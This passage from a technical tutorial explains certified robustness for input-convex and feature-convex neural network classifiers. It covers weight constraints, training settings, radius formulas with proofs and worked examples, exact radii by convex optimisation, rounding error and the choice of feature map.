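| Clipping | Replace w with max(w, 0) after each update | Yes, after the clip | Cancels part of some updates |
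| Squaring | w = u² | Yes | The gradient vanishes at zero |
| Exponential or softplus | w = eᵘ or log(1 + eᵘ) | Yes, and never exactly zero | Small weights barely move |
| Exponentiating negative weights | Replace a negative w with e^(w − 5) after each update | Yes | No weight that turns negative can become exactly zero |
| Soft penalty | Add a cost for negative w to the loss | No | Leaves some negative weights |

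The best way to keep weights non-negative has varied between experiments. Sivaprasad and colleagues tried clipping, absolute values, shifting all the weights upward and exponentiating the negative ones, and got the best results from exponentiation. Their rule turns a weight of −0.01 into 0.0067 and a weight of −1 into 0.0025. *Learning Physics-Consistent Material Behavior from Dynamic Displacements* (2024), which uses an ICNN to model the energy density of a material, found clipping better than softplus.

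Siahkoohi proposes a modified softplus in which a second network shifts u based on each training batch. In an image reconstruction task where weights had become stuck near zero, the modified version reached the same quality as ordinary softplus about three times faster. The two performed similarly when almost no weights got stuck. None of Siahkoohi's tests involved classification, so clipping remains a sensible first choice for a certified classifier. Clipping is exact, takes one line of code and was the method Pfrommer and colleagues used.

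How well a method of keeping weights nonnegative works also depends on the initial weights. Pfrommer and colleagues start their constrained weights at 0.005 or less. With softplus, all of these weights would start in the range where training barely changes them. In Siahkoohi's image task, a network using ordinary softplus failed to train at all from the initial weights that Hoedt and Klambauer recommend.

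### The training recipe of Pfrommer and colleagues

Pfrommer and colleagues trained two kinds of network on four tasks. One was a perceptron with hidden layers of 200 and 50 units, passthrough connections and no feature map, which they used to distinguish handwritten 3s from 8s in MNIST and one family of malware from others in Malimg. For 28 × 28-pixel digits, the ICNN equations give this network about 207,000 weights, of which only the 10,000 between the hidden layers and the 50 leading to the output must be nonnegative.

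The experiments on Fashion-MNIST (shirts versus T-shirts) and CIFAR-10 (cats versus dogs) used a convex ConvNet. Batch normalization and ReLU follow each convolution, and a final linear layer computes the score. Residual links replace the passthrough connections, so every convolution after the first keeps the number of channels and the image size constant. Because the first convolution can have negative weights, giving it a larger kernel generally improved performance.

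| | MNIST 3s and 8s | Malimg | Fashion-MNIST shirts | CIFAR-10 cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | 200 and 50 units | 200 and 50 units | 3 convolutions, 4 channels | 5 convolutions, 16 channels |
| First kernel | – | – | 5 × 5 | 11 × 11 |
| Later kernels | – | – | 3 × 3 | 3 × 3 |
| Passes through the data | 60 | 150 | 60 | 150 |
| Batch size | 64 | 32 | 64 | 64 |
| Jacobian penalty λ | 0.01 | 0.075 | 0.01 | 0.0075 |

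The constrained weights start at random values between 0 and 0.003 in linear layers and between 0 and 0.005 in convolutions. Standard initialization draws weights with an average of zero, so positive and negative contributions roughly cancel. Nonnegative weights don't allow this cancellation, so weights of ordinary size would make the activations grow from layer to layer. Pfrommer and colleagues chose these ranges by trial and found they made training more stable. Hoedt and Klambauer later derived initial weights from theory.

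Training minimises the standard binary cross-entropy loss, which is log(1 + e⁻ᵍ) for a class 1 example with score g and log(1 + eᵍ) for a class 2 example. This raises the scores of class 1 examples and lowers those of class 2. The optimiser is stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9 and a learning rate that starts at 0.001 and is repeatedly multiplied by 0.99. The paper's appendix describes clipping after every gradient step in one passage and after every pass through the data in another. Either schedule produces a convex network as long as the last step before saving the weights is a clip.

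### The Jacobian penalty

A large certified radius requires a high score and a gentle slope. Cross-entropy rewards high scores for class 1 but does not directly limit the slope, so Pfrommer and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the network's Jacobian. Because the network has only one output, the Jacobian is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, and its size is the gradient's ℓ2 norm. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the cross-entropy loss.

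Shrinking the whole score g would reduce the penalty without increasing the radius, because halving g everywhere halves both the score and its gradient. Cross-entropy discourages this, since smaller scores raise the loss on examples the network already classifies correctly. Together, the two terms favour a network that separates the classes with as little slope as possible.

Pfrommer and colleagues varied λ on the cats and dogs, starting from zero. The penalty enlarged the certified radii and reduced clean accuracy, and beyond a certain point, increasing λ brought little further benefit. They describe the loss of accuracy at their chosen settings as minimal. The useful value depends on the data, since λ for Malimg is ten times that for CIFAR-10. A practical approach is to train with several values, including zero, and compare clean and certified accuracy on validation data. The choice of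 λ doesn't affect whether the certificates are valid, because the penalty changes the weights but not the constraints on them.

### Setting τ

The last step is to set the threshold τ. Pfrommer and colleagues compute the ROC curve, which plots the share of class 1 inputs detected against the share of class 2 inputs wrongly flagged as the threshold varies. They then choose the point where the clean accuracies on the two classes are closest.

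Suppose five class 1 examples have scores 3.1, 1.4, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.9, and five class 2 examples have scores 0.3, −0.5, −1.1, −1.8 and −2.5. With τ = 0, the classifier labels three of the class 1 examples and four of the class 2 examples correctly. Raising τ to 0.4 moves the class 1 example at −0.2 above zero but keeps the class 2 example at −0.5 below it, so accuracy on each class is 80%.

Pfrommer and colleagues chose τ to balance the accuracies on test data. A detector in use should have its τ chosen on separate validation data, because choosing it on the test set makes the reported accuracy slightly too high. Changing τ needs no retraining, since it is equivalent to changing the last bias.

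### Mistakes that silently break convexity

A network that is not quite convex still trains, makes sensible predictions and produces certificates, but the certificates may be false. The following table lists common causes of non-convexity.

| Mistake | Why it matters | Numerical check |
|---|---|---|
| Saving the weights after an update but before the clip | Some constrained weights may be negative | Load the saved file and find the smallest entry of each Aₖ and of a. None may be below zero |
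| Leaving a layer out of the clipping, often the final one | The score can subtract a convex unit | Count the constrained weights and compare the total with the number that the equations give |
| A negative batch normalization scale | It turns a convex unit upside down | Find the smallest γ after the first ReLU. It may not be below zero |
| Batch normalization left in training mode | The score depends on the other inputs in the batch | Score one input alone and in two different batches. All three scores must match |
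| An unsuitable activation function, such as GELU, SiLU, tanh or ELU with a scale above 1 | It bends downward somewhere | Evaluate it at evenly spaced points. The differences between neighbours may never be negative and may never shrink |
| A link with negative weights that starts from a hidden layer | Only links from the input may have negative weights | For the link's source f, compare f at the midpoint of two inputs with the average of f at both. They must be equal |
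| Certifying the probability instead of the score | The sigmoid function, which turns scores into probabilities, is not convex | Look at the range of the certified outputs. If all of them lie between 0 and 1, they are probably probabilities |

Certifying the probability instead of the score can cause very large errors. For example, if the score is g(x) = x, the point x = 10 is a distance of 10 from class 2. The sigmoid gives this point a probability of 0.99995, about 0.5 above the decision threshold, but has a slope of only 0.000045 there. Dividing 0.5 by that slope would give a "certified" radius of about 11,000.

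Two tests of the whole network help catch errors that the table omits. The midpoint test draws pairs of inputs and checks that the score at their midpoint is no higher than the average of their scores. The tangent test checks the inequality behind the certificate, g(y) ≥ g(x) + ∇g(x)·(y − x), where ∇g(x) is the gradient at x. Both need a small tolerance for rounding errors.

Suppose a programming error changes the second output weight of the small network from 1 to −1. The score is then −1 at (1, −1) and −3 at (−3, −1), with an average of −2. At the midpoint, (−1, −1), the score is −1, which is higher than the average, so the network is not convex.

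The pairs should include inputs that are far apart, because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and two inputs on the same linear piece pass both tests even if the network is not convex. A clear failure shows that something is wrong. Passes are evidence of convexity, but the proof comes from the signs of the weights and the choice of layers. If the classifier has a feature map, the tests should use points in feature space, because the score need not be convex in the raw input.

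## Computing the certified radius

Pfrommer and colleagues turned the tangent argument into a formula. If a feature-convex classifier assigns an input x to class 1, no perturbation δ with a norm below

r(x) = g(φ(x)) / (Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖*)

can move it to class 2. Here φ is the feature map, g is the convex score including the threshold τ, and ∇g(φ(x)) is a subgradient of g at φ(x). The star marks the dual norm, and Lip(φ) is the Lipschitz constant of φ in the norm that measures δ. For an input-convex classifier, which has no feature map, the formula reduces to the rule given earlier, g(x)/‖∇g(x)‖*.

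The numerator measures how far the score is above the decision threshold. In the denominator, the dual norm measures how steep the tangent plane is in feature space, and Lip(φ) bounds how fast the features can change with the input.

### Proof in three inequalities

Let Δ = φ(x + δ) − φ(x) be the change in the features. Because g is convex, it never falls below its tangent plane, however large the change:

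g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) + ∇g(φ(x))·Δ.

The attacker wants the last term to be as negative as possible. Hölder's inequality limits it by the product of a norm and its dual norm:

∇g(φ(x))·Δ ≥ −‖∇g(φ(x))‖* · ‖Δ‖.

This covers every direction at once, so there is no need to guess which one the attacker will choose. Finally, the Lipschitz constant converts a change in the features into a change in the input:

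‖Δ‖ ≤ Lip(φ) · ‖δ‖.

Together, these give

g(φ(x + δ)) ≥ g(φ(x)) − Lip(φ) · ‖∇g(φ(x))‖* · ‖δ‖,

and the right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ < r(x). At a distance of exactly r(x) the score may be zero, which counts as class 2, so the guarantee excludes the surface of the ball.

The formula fails if the subgradient is zero. The tangent plane is then flat and positive, so the score is positive everywhere and the classifier never predicts class 2. This gives a useful check on an implementation. If a classifier predicts class 2 for some inputs but has a zero gradient at a class 1 input, then either g is not convex or rounding has reduced the gradient to zero.

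### The calculation

The proof uses nothing about the network except the convexity of g, and the calculation is short:

1. Run a forward pass to get φ(x) and the score. Stop if the score is not positive, because the input is in class 2.
2. Run a backward pass from the score to the features to get the gradient.
3. Take the dual norm of the gradient, multiply it by Lip(φ), and divide the score by the result.

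The same gradient serves all three norms, so further radii cost almost nothing.

The backward pass must stop at the features, because continuing it to the raw input can produce false certificates. For example, if φ(x) = (x, |x|) and g(u, v) = 1 + u − v, an input's score is 1 + x − |x|. The score is 1 for every positive x, so at x = 3 its slope in the raw input is zero, and using that slope would give an unlimited radius. Yet every input at or below −0.5 is in class 2. The gradient in feature space is (1, −1), with an ℓ2 norm of √2, and φ stretches distances by at most √2. The correct formula therefore gives a radius of 1/(√2 · √2) = 0.5, which is below the true distance of 3.5.

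### A worked example

The small network from the previous section has the score

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂) − 1.

At (2, 1), the inputs to the classifier's two hidden units are 4 and −1. Only the first unit is active, so the score is 3 and the gradient is (1, 2). The dual norms of this gradient are 2 for ℓ1 perturbations, √5 for ℓ2 and 3 for ℓ∞. Dividing the score by these norms gives certified radii of 1.5, 1.34 and 1.

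All three radii are exact, because in each norm a perturbation of that size can bring the score to zero. In the ℓ1 norm, lowering x₂ by 1.5 gives (2, −0.5). The nearest class 2 point is (1.4, −0.2) in the ℓ2 norm and (1, 0) in the ℓ∞ norm.

At (2, 3), both units are active. The score is 8 + 1 − 1 = 8 and the gradient is (0, 3), so every norm gives a radius of 8/3, about 2.67. The true ℓ2 distance is larger. The nearest part of the boundary is the line x₁ + 2x₂ = 1, at a distance of 7/√5, about 3.13.

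| Input | Radius | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | Certified | 1.5 | 1.34 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | Exact | 1.5 | 1.34 | 1 |
| (2, 3) | Certified | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| (2, 3) | Exact | 3.5 | 3.13 | 2.67 |

The slack at (2, 3) comes from the second unit. As x₂ falls, the score at first drops by 3 per unit of movement, which matches the slope of the tangent. Below (2, 2) the second unit is inactive and the score drops by only 2 per unit, so it reaches zero after a move of 3.5 instead of 2.67. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attacker can lower x₁ at the same time without making the perturbation larger. This keeps the second unit active all the way to the boundary, so the certificate is exact in that norm.

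In any convex classifier, the rate at which the score falls along a straight path can stay the same or decrease, but never increase. The tangent matches the score while the score stays linear, then drops further below it as the path crosses into flatter pieces. This gap can grow larger for inputs far from the boundary because the path is longer.

The slack depends on the score as well as on the decision regions. The scores |x| − 1 and x² − 1 define the same two classes, but at x = 3 the first gives a certified radius of 2, which is the exact distance to the boundary, while the second gives 1.33.

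The feature map can also make the certified radius smaller than it needs to be. Its Lipschitz constant measures the most it stretches distances anywhere, which may be larger than the stretch near x. The certificate also covers points in feature space that no input produces, such as (1, 5) when the features are x and |x|. In the example with the score 1 + x − |x|, g is linear, so the feature map causes the whole gap between 0.5 and 3.5.

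At a corner, a convex function has many subgradients, but automatic differentiation, which software uses to compute gradients, returns only one. Liu, Hu and Peng (2026) worked out the full set for an ICNN in *Dual Certified White-Box Inference for Input Convex Neural Networks*. When a ReLU unit's input is exactly zero, its contribution to the slope can be anything from zero to its full value when the unit is active. Software usually sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0, which is within this range, so the backward pass gives a valid subgradient and a valid radius.

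Different subgradients at the same input can give different radii. At (1, 1), the small network's score is 2 and the second unit's input is zero. Counting that unit as inactive gives the gradient (1, 2) and an ℓ2 radius of 0.89, which is the true distance to the decision boundary. Counting it as active gives (0, 3) and a radius of 0.67. Both certificates are correct, so one can compute several and keep the largest radius.

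### Exact radii by convex optimisation

For an input-convex classifier, it is possible to remove the slack altogether. The exact radius at x is the distance to the class 2 region:

minimise ‖z − x‖ over all inputs z with g(z) ≤ 0.

The distance is a convex function of z and the region is a convex set, so minimizing the distance over the region is a convex program, and every local minimum is global. For a general ReLU network, the same calculation is NP-hard, as *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) notes.

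With ReLU activations and the ℓ1 norm, the problem becomes a linear program. It has a variable for each coordinate of z, a variable tᵢ for the size of each coordinate's change, and a vector uₖ for each hidden layer:

minimise t₁ + … + t_d, subject to

- −tᵢ ≤ zᵢ − xᵢ ≤ tᵢ for every coordinate i
- u₁ ≥ C₁z + b₁ and u₁ ≥ 0
- uₖ ≥ Aₖuₖ₋₁ + Cₖz + bₖ and uₖ ≥ 0 for each later hidden layer
- a·u + c·z + b ≤ 0, where u is the last hidden layer.

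For the ℓ∞ norm, a single t replaces all the tᵢ. For the ℓ2 norm, the constraints on z − x disappear and the objective becomes the squared distance, so the problem becomes a convex quadratic program.

The constraints let each uₖ exceed the network's true activations, but this cannot produce a wrong answer. Since the weights Aₖ and a are nonnegative, overestimates in one layer can only raise the values in the next, and ultimately the score. If the inflated score is at or below zero, the true score is too. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira prove that this relaxation is exact whenever a larger network output can never improve the objective or help satisfy a constraint, which is the case here. In an ordinary network, a negative weight could turn an activation that is too large into a score that is too low.

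For a small network such as the MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 200 and 50 units, the ℓ1 version of the program has only 784 + 784 + 250 = 1,818 variables.

Extra linear constraints can describe the attacker's limits. For example, pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, but the radius from the closed formula also covers impossible images outside that range. If the small network's inputs can't be negative, the ℓ1 attack that moved (2, 1) to (2, −0.5) is impossible. The smallest remaining attack lowers both coordinates by 1, so the exact radius rises from 1.5 to 2.

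In the doctoral thesis *Provably Robust Machine Learning through Structure-Aware Computation*, Anderson (2024), one of the inventors of feature-convex networks, instead fixes a convex set of possible inputs and finds the lowest score within it. If that score is positive, the whole set is safe. Otherwise, the minimising input is the worst possible attack. The thesis extends this to all ReLU networks by rewriting each one as a minimum of several maxima of linear functions and solving an equivalent convex problem. A convex network needs only one maximum, but the rewritten form of a general network may be enormous because the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units.

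A solver that stops early can still provide a valid certificate. The derivation uses the tangent at a point y other than x. That tangent also lies below the score everywhere, so if its value at x is positive, an input-convex classifier's radius at x is at least

(g(y) + ∇g(y)·(x − y)) / ‖∇g(y)‖*.

For the input (2, 3), take y = (0.6, 0.2), the nearest boundary point. The score there is 0 and the gradient is (1, 2), so the tangent's value at (2, 3) is 1.4 + 5.6 = 7. The formula then gives 7/√5, the exact ℓ2 radius. A rough estimate of the nearest point would give a somewhat smaller but still valid radius. The distance from the input to any class 2 point the solver finds is an upper limit on the radius, so the gap between this limit and the certified radius shows how much a longer search could gain.

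When the classifier has a feature map, the set of inputs with g(φ(z)) ≤ 0 may not be convex. One can still compute the exact distance from φ(x) to the region g ≤ 0 in feature space and divide it by Lip(φ) to get a certified radius. This removes the slack from the curvature of g but not the slack from the feature map.

Solving the convex program is worthwhile when a decision depends on a particular radius and the closed formula certifies a slightly smaller one. An efficient procedure is to compute the closed formula for every input, try an ordinary attack on those it fails to certify, and run the convex program only on inputs that remain unsettled. Comparing exact and certified radii on a sample of inputs also helps explain a weak result. If the exact radii are much larger, better certification will help. Otherwise, the decision boundary is close to the inputs, and only a different classifier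 can improve the result. For a detector that must certify every file as it arrives, the closed formula is usually the only practical choice.

### Certificates for the non-sensitive class

An input in class 2 is safe within a ball if the highest score in the ball is at or below zero. The tangent plane gives only a lower bound on the score, so it can't prove this.

Finding the exact highest score means maximising a convex function, which can have many local maxima. For example, if the score is x² − 1, the input is 0.2 and changes of up to 0.9 are allowed, x can range from −0.7 to 1.1. An uphill search that starts at −0.1 ends at −0.7, where the score is −0.51, so the input looks safe. But at the other end of the interval, the score is 0.21.

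The ℓ1 norm is an exception. The ℓ1 ball of radius r around x has 2d corners, where d is the number of coordinates. Each corner is x with one coordinate raised or lowered by r. Every point in the ball is a weighted average of the corners. If all the corners are in class 2, so is the whole ball, because class 2 is convex and therefore contains all weighted averages of its points. If any corner is in class 1, the ball is not safe. For an input-convex classifier, checking the corners is therefore an exact test of whether the ball is safe.

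Checking whether a given ℓ1 radius is safe for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, takes 6,144 forward passes, two per value. A Malimg file with 262,144 bytes needs 524,288. This is far more than the single forward and backward pass needed for class 1, but the passes are independent and can run in large batches.

For the small network, the ℓ1 ball has four corners. The input (1, −1) has a score of −1. The score reaches zero after a move of 2 to the right, 3 to the left or 1 upward, but never after a move downward. The exact ℓ1 radius is therefore 1, the smallest of these distances.

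Finding the largest safe radius for an image takes only slightly more work than checking a single radius. The search goes through the 6,144 directions in random order and keeps the smallest distance to the boundary found so far. In each new direction, one forward pass at that distance shows whether the boundary is closer. If it is, repeatedly halving the interval finds the new smallest distance. Because the order is random, this happens only about nine times on average, so at 20 halvings each, the search adds fewer than 200 passes to the 6,144.

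With a feature map, the same test works on the corners of a ball in feature space with radius Lip(φ) · r. The result is no longer exact, because the feature-space ball contains points that no input produces. The CIFAR-10 classifier of Pfrommer and colleagues has 6,144 features, so the test would take 12,288 passes through the convex network.

Checking every corner doesn't work for the other norms. An ℓ∞ ball has 2^d corners, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a number with 925 digits. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira use these corners to bound an ICNN from above over a box, and how much computation their method needs depends mainly on the number of inputs. That is manageable for the optimisation problems they study, which have few inputs, but not for images. An ℓ2 ball has no corners, and the highest score can be anywhere on its surface.

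No exact method is likely to be fast in every case. Das, Froese and colleagues (2026) study the Lipschitz constant of an ICNN with one hidden layer in *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks*. This constant can be computed in polynomial time for the ℓ1 norm, but computing it for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ is NP-hard, by a result that Bodlaender and colleagues proved in 1990.

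The hardness carries over to class 2 certificates. A network with one hidden layer, no hidden biases and an output bias of −1 has a score of −1 at the origin. Along any ray from the origin, the score changes linearly with distance, and in the steepest direction it rises at the rate L, the Lipschitz constant. The exact class 2 radius at the origin is therefore 1/L, so a fast method for finding that radius would also give L. The small network has this form. Its steepest gradient is (0, 3), so L is 3 in all three norms and the radius at the origin is 1/3.

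The difficulty arises because a network can represent many linear pieces with few hidden units. A network with 250 hidden units may have far too many pieces to list. If the score is instead the maximum of a short explicit list of linear functions, as in the convex polytope machine, class 2 certificates are easy to compute in any norm. An input leaves class 2 as soon as one function becomes positive, so the radius is the smallest distance to a point where any function reaches zero. For each function, this distance is the amount by which it is below zero divided by the dual norm of its slopes. For the small network at (1, −1), the functions x₁ + 2x₂ − 1, −x₁ + x₂ − 1 and 3x₂ − 1 give ℓ2 distances of 0.89, 2.12 and 1.33, so the exact radius is 0.89.

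For such a network, a conservative radius may be enough. An ℓ1 radius of R for a class 2 input guarantees an ℓ2 radius of at least R/√d and an ℓ∞ radius of at least R/d. For CIFAR-10, these are about R/55 and R/3,072. Bound propagation may certify a larger radius, since it works directly with the ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball.

### Why ℓ1 radii grow with dimension

Class 1 radii can differ greatly between norms because the ℓ1 radius depends on the largest slope and the ℓ∞ radius depends on the sum of the slopes. The following table shows this for an input-convex classifier on a CIFAR-10 image with a score of 3. The slopes sum to 30.72 in every row.

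| How the slope is spread | ℓ1 radius | ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 on each of 3,072 values | 300 | 5.4 | 0.098 |
| 0.3072 on each of 100 values | 9.8 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 30.72 on one value | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |

The ratio of the ℓ1 radius to the ℓ∞ radius is the sum of the slopes divided by the largest slope. When the slopes are equal, the ratio is the number of values the classifier relies on.

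Pfrommer and colleagues suggest this is probably why their method's biggest advantage over its rivals is in the ℓ1 norm. As images get larger, a classifier naturally depends less on any one pixel, so the largest slope shrinks, while the sum of the slopes tends to grow with the number of pixels. Their Jacobian penalty may contribute, because for a given sum of slopes, the ℓ2 norm is smallest when the slopes are all equal.

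Radii in different norms can't be compared directly because the norms use different scales. In the first row of the table, the ℓ1 radius of 300 is about 10% of 3,072, the largest possible ℓ1 distance between two images. The ℓ∞ radius of 0.098 is also about 10% of its maximum of 1. Which certificate is stronger depends on the attack. The ℓ1 certificate covers any change to 299 of the values, even from black to white. The ℓ2 certificate covers such changes to only 29 values. The ℓ∞ certificate covers none of them, but it does cover a faint change to the whole image.

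Certifying each norm directly is an advantage over methods designed for one norm. An ℓ2 certificate of 5.4 from another method guarantees an ℓ1 radius of only 5.4, because a change to a single value has the same size in both norms. The convex classifier in the first row has the same ℓ2 radius, but its ℓ1 radius is 300.

### Rounding error

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the results of their calculations. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that rounding can make certified radii too large, and gives adversarial inputs inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and verified neural networks. Linear classifiers are the simplest convex classifiers, and their certificates are exact, so any rounding error that increases the radius makes the certificate false.

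The errors are usually tiny. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates in three image classifiers that ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A formally verified program had computed the certificates without rounding, so the errors could come only from the networks. Murray found false certificates at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, but none for test images at the radii that matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, false certificates appeared at radii up to about 0.009.

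An attacker who controls the weights can make the errors much larger. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in an MNIST network's last hidden layer and adjusted the output bias to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but subtracting two huge numbers leaves a large rounding error. Accuracy stayed above 98%, yet at least 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had false certificates at the standard radius of 0.3. The same attack would work on an ICNN because its biases can have any sign. A check for negative weights would not reveal it.

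A safety margin deals with both cases if one can bound the error. Suppose the computed score is within η of the exact score everywhere in the ball. Subtracting 2η from the computed score before dividing then makes the certificate valid, with one η for the error at x and another for the error at the perturbed input. The division also rounds, so a careful implementation rounds the numerator down and the denominator up. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* recommends doing this with interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number in the calculation.

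## Choosing the feature map

A feature map φ lets class 2 occupy regions that a convex score on the raw input can't produce. Class 2 consists of the inputs whose features fall in a convex region, and in input space that set can be curved or come in separate pieces. The certificate still holds, because its proof only requires the score to be convex in feature space.

The map must be nonlinear to help, because if φ(x) = Wx for a matrix W, g(φ(x)) is still convex in x. To distinguish cats from dogs, Pfrommer and colleagues use φ(x) = (x − μ, |x − μ|), where μ is the average of each colour channel over the dataset and the absolute value applies to each coordinate. Both halves of this map are convex, but the score g(φ(x)) need not be, because g can decrease as a feature increases, and composing convex functions guarantees a convex result only when the outer function is nondecreasing.

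On either side of μ, the map is a linear function plus a constant, so the score is still convex there. In one dimension, class 2 can therefore have at most one interval on each side of μ. If μ = 0 and class 2 contains 1 and 3 but not 2, this map doesn't help, but adding |x − 2| as a feature would.

### Convex separation and the kernel trick

Pfrommer and colleagues compare their map to the kernel trick. When no flat boundary can separate the classes in the original space, support vector machines use this trick to map the data into a space with more dimensions, where a flat boundary may be enough. A feature-convex classifier needs only convex separability in the new space, which is a weaker condition than separability by a flat boundary.

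Suppose class 2 lies at distances between 1 and 2 from zero, and class 1 lies near zero and beyond ±3. These classes aren't linearly separable in the features x and |x|. For x ≥ 0, a linear function of the features is a straight line in x, so it can't be positive at 0, negative at 1.5 and positive again at 3. The score max(1 − |x|, |x| − 2) has these signs and is convex in the features.

A certificate requires a Lipschitz constant for the feature map, although the kernel trick does not. Squares are common features for support vector machines, but a certificate can use them only if the inputs are bounded. If pixel values stay between 0 and 1, the map (x, x²) has Lipschitz constants of 3 in the ℓ1 norm, √5 in the ℓ2 norm and 2 in the ℓ∞ norm.

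A feature map can also make a convex head (the part of the classifier that computes the score from the features) unnecessary. In the cluster-and-ring example, |x₁| + |x₂| is small throughout the cluster and large throughout the ring, so a linear function of the features separates the classes.

### Lipschitz constants of the absolute-value map

Suppose an attacker changes x by δ. The first half of φ changes by exactly δ, because μ cancels. In the second half, each coordinate changes by at most |δᵢ|, because the absolute values of two numbers never differ by more than the numbers themselves. The whole change in the features is therefore at most

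- ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₁ = 2‖δ‖₁ in the ℓ1 norm
- √(‖δ‖₂² + ‖δ‖₂²) = √2 · ‖δ‖₂ in the ℓ2 norm
- max(‖δ‖∞, ‖δ‖∞) = ‖δ‖∞ in the ℓ∞ norm.

The constants are at most 2, √2 and 1 for any number of pixels. These bounds can't be lowered, because a change that keeps every coordinate on the same side of μ reaches all three.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose the sensitive class lies near 0 and the other class lies beyond ±2. No input-convex classifier can separate them, because a convex region that contains −2 and 2 also contains 0. With μ = 0, the features are u = x and v = |x|, and the score g(u, v) = 1.5 − v separates the classes. Its gradient (0, −1) has norm 1 in all three dual norms, so the radius at x = 0 is 1.5 divided by Lip(φ).

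| Norm | Lip(φ) | Certified radius at x = 0 | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| ℓ2 | √2 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The true distance is the same in each row because all norms agree in one dimension. The score is linear in the features, so the slack comes entirely from φ. Moving x from 0 to 0.75 moves the features from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0.75), a change with an ℓ1 norm of 1.5. The formula must allow for a change of 1.5 in v alone, which would put the features on the decision boundary at (0, 1.5). But no input has those features, since |x| can't be 1.5 when x is 0.

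The same impossible point, (0, 1.5), limits the ℓ2 radius. In the ℓ∞ norm, the feature-space ball is a square, and its edge meets the boundary at (1.5, 1.5) as well as at (0, 1.5). The point (1.5, 1.5) corresponds to a real input, x = 1.5, so the certificate is exact.

For this map, a different formula removes much of the slack. Let p be the part of g's gradient that belongs to x − μ, and q the part that belongs to |x − μ|. Changing coordinate i by δᵢ lowers the tangent plane by at most (|pᵢ| + |qᵢ|) · |δᵢ|, so

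g(φ(x)) / ‖ |p| + |q| ‖*

is also a valid radius. It takes no extra passes through the network and is never smaller than the general formula's radius. In the example, p is 0 and q is −1, so the radius is 1.5 in all three norms. The formula can increase ℓ1 radii by a factor of up to 2 and ℓ2 radii by up to √2, but it leaves ℓ∞ radii unchanged.

The certified radius can still be smaller than the true distance for inputs far from μ. For example, the earlier score 1 + x − |x| has a certified radius of only 0.5 at x = 3, where the true distance is 3.5. For the ℓ∞ norm, a slightly longer calculation reduces this gap. Each coordinate can move by up to r independently of the others, and its contribution to the tangent plane is lowest when it moves by −r, moves by r or reaches μ. Checking these three cases for each coordinate shows whether a given r is safe. In this example, the check certifies every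 r below 3.5.

### With and without the map on cats and dogs

Pfrommer and colleagues trained the same convolutional network with and without the feature map, using first cats and then dogs as the sensitive class. Both versions normalise their inputs in the first layer, so normalisation does not explain the differences between them. Without the map, clean accuracy fell in both cases, but the certified radii were generally larger. Pfrommer and colleagues attribute the larger radii to the absence of the factor Lip(φ), though this can't explain any gain in the ℓ∞ norm, where the factor is 1.

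Without the map, the network's clean accuracy was about 7 points higher when it certified dogs than when it certified cats. With the map, it performed about equally whichever class it certified. Two other networks, trained without the map or random cropping and flipping, showed a similar gap, with balanced test accuracies of 63.9% for certifying dogs and 57.3% for certifying cats.

Pfrommer and colleagues connect this gap to convex separability, which depends on the order of the classes. But the training pictures are convexly separable in both orders, so the order seems to affect how easily training finds a good region, or how well that region works on new pictures.

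A feature map was unnecessary for MNIST and Malimg, and this one helped little with the Fashion-MNIST shirts. It is sensible to start without a map and try this one if validation accuracy is poor. Results with and without it should be compared by certified accuracy at the radius that matters.

### Learned maps with a Lipschitz constraint

Pfrommer and colleagues left more sophisticated feature maps to future work. One candidate is a network whose layers never increase distances, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Whether that bound holds exactly depends on how training enforces it. As Brau and colleagues explain, a penalty in the loss only pushes the weight matrices towards the required form, so the constant may end up slightly above 1. Computing the weights from unrestricted parameters can guarantee the bound, as can an optimiser that keeps the matrices within the allowed set.

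Estimating a layer's constant after training can also go wrong. The usual method, power iteration, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large.

Good maps of this kind already exist. LipNeXt, a billion-parameter design by Hu and colleagues, has an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 1. Its activation function takes the absolute value of some coordinates and leaves the others unchanged, which resembles the map for cats and dogs. The activation function avoids the factor of √2 because no coordinate appears twice in its output.

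In principle, a convex head adds nothing to such a network. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that certain networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant on a bounded region. These functions include the signed distance to the decision boundary, which is positive in class 1 and negative in class 2. A large enough network with a linear head can therefore come close to the best possible certified radii for both classes, while the convex head's tangent certifies only one.

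A convex head might still help a network of limited size. A linear head has the same slope everywhere, but a convex head can be flatter around some inputs and give them larger radii. But the large ℓ1 radii would probably disappear, because a layer that preserves ℓ2 distances can spread a change in one pixel over all d features, multiplying the change's ℓ1 norm by up to √d.

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to pair a learned Lipschitz feature extractor with a convex head, although a little-known attempt may exist. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) comes close, with a convolutional extractor and a linear head. The extractor has D blocks, each with an ℓ∞ constant of at most λ < 1, and an optional first stage with constant L. The correct class has a score of Γ at the original input, and all other classes have a score of zero. The prediction is provably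 safe against ℓ∞ changes of size ε if

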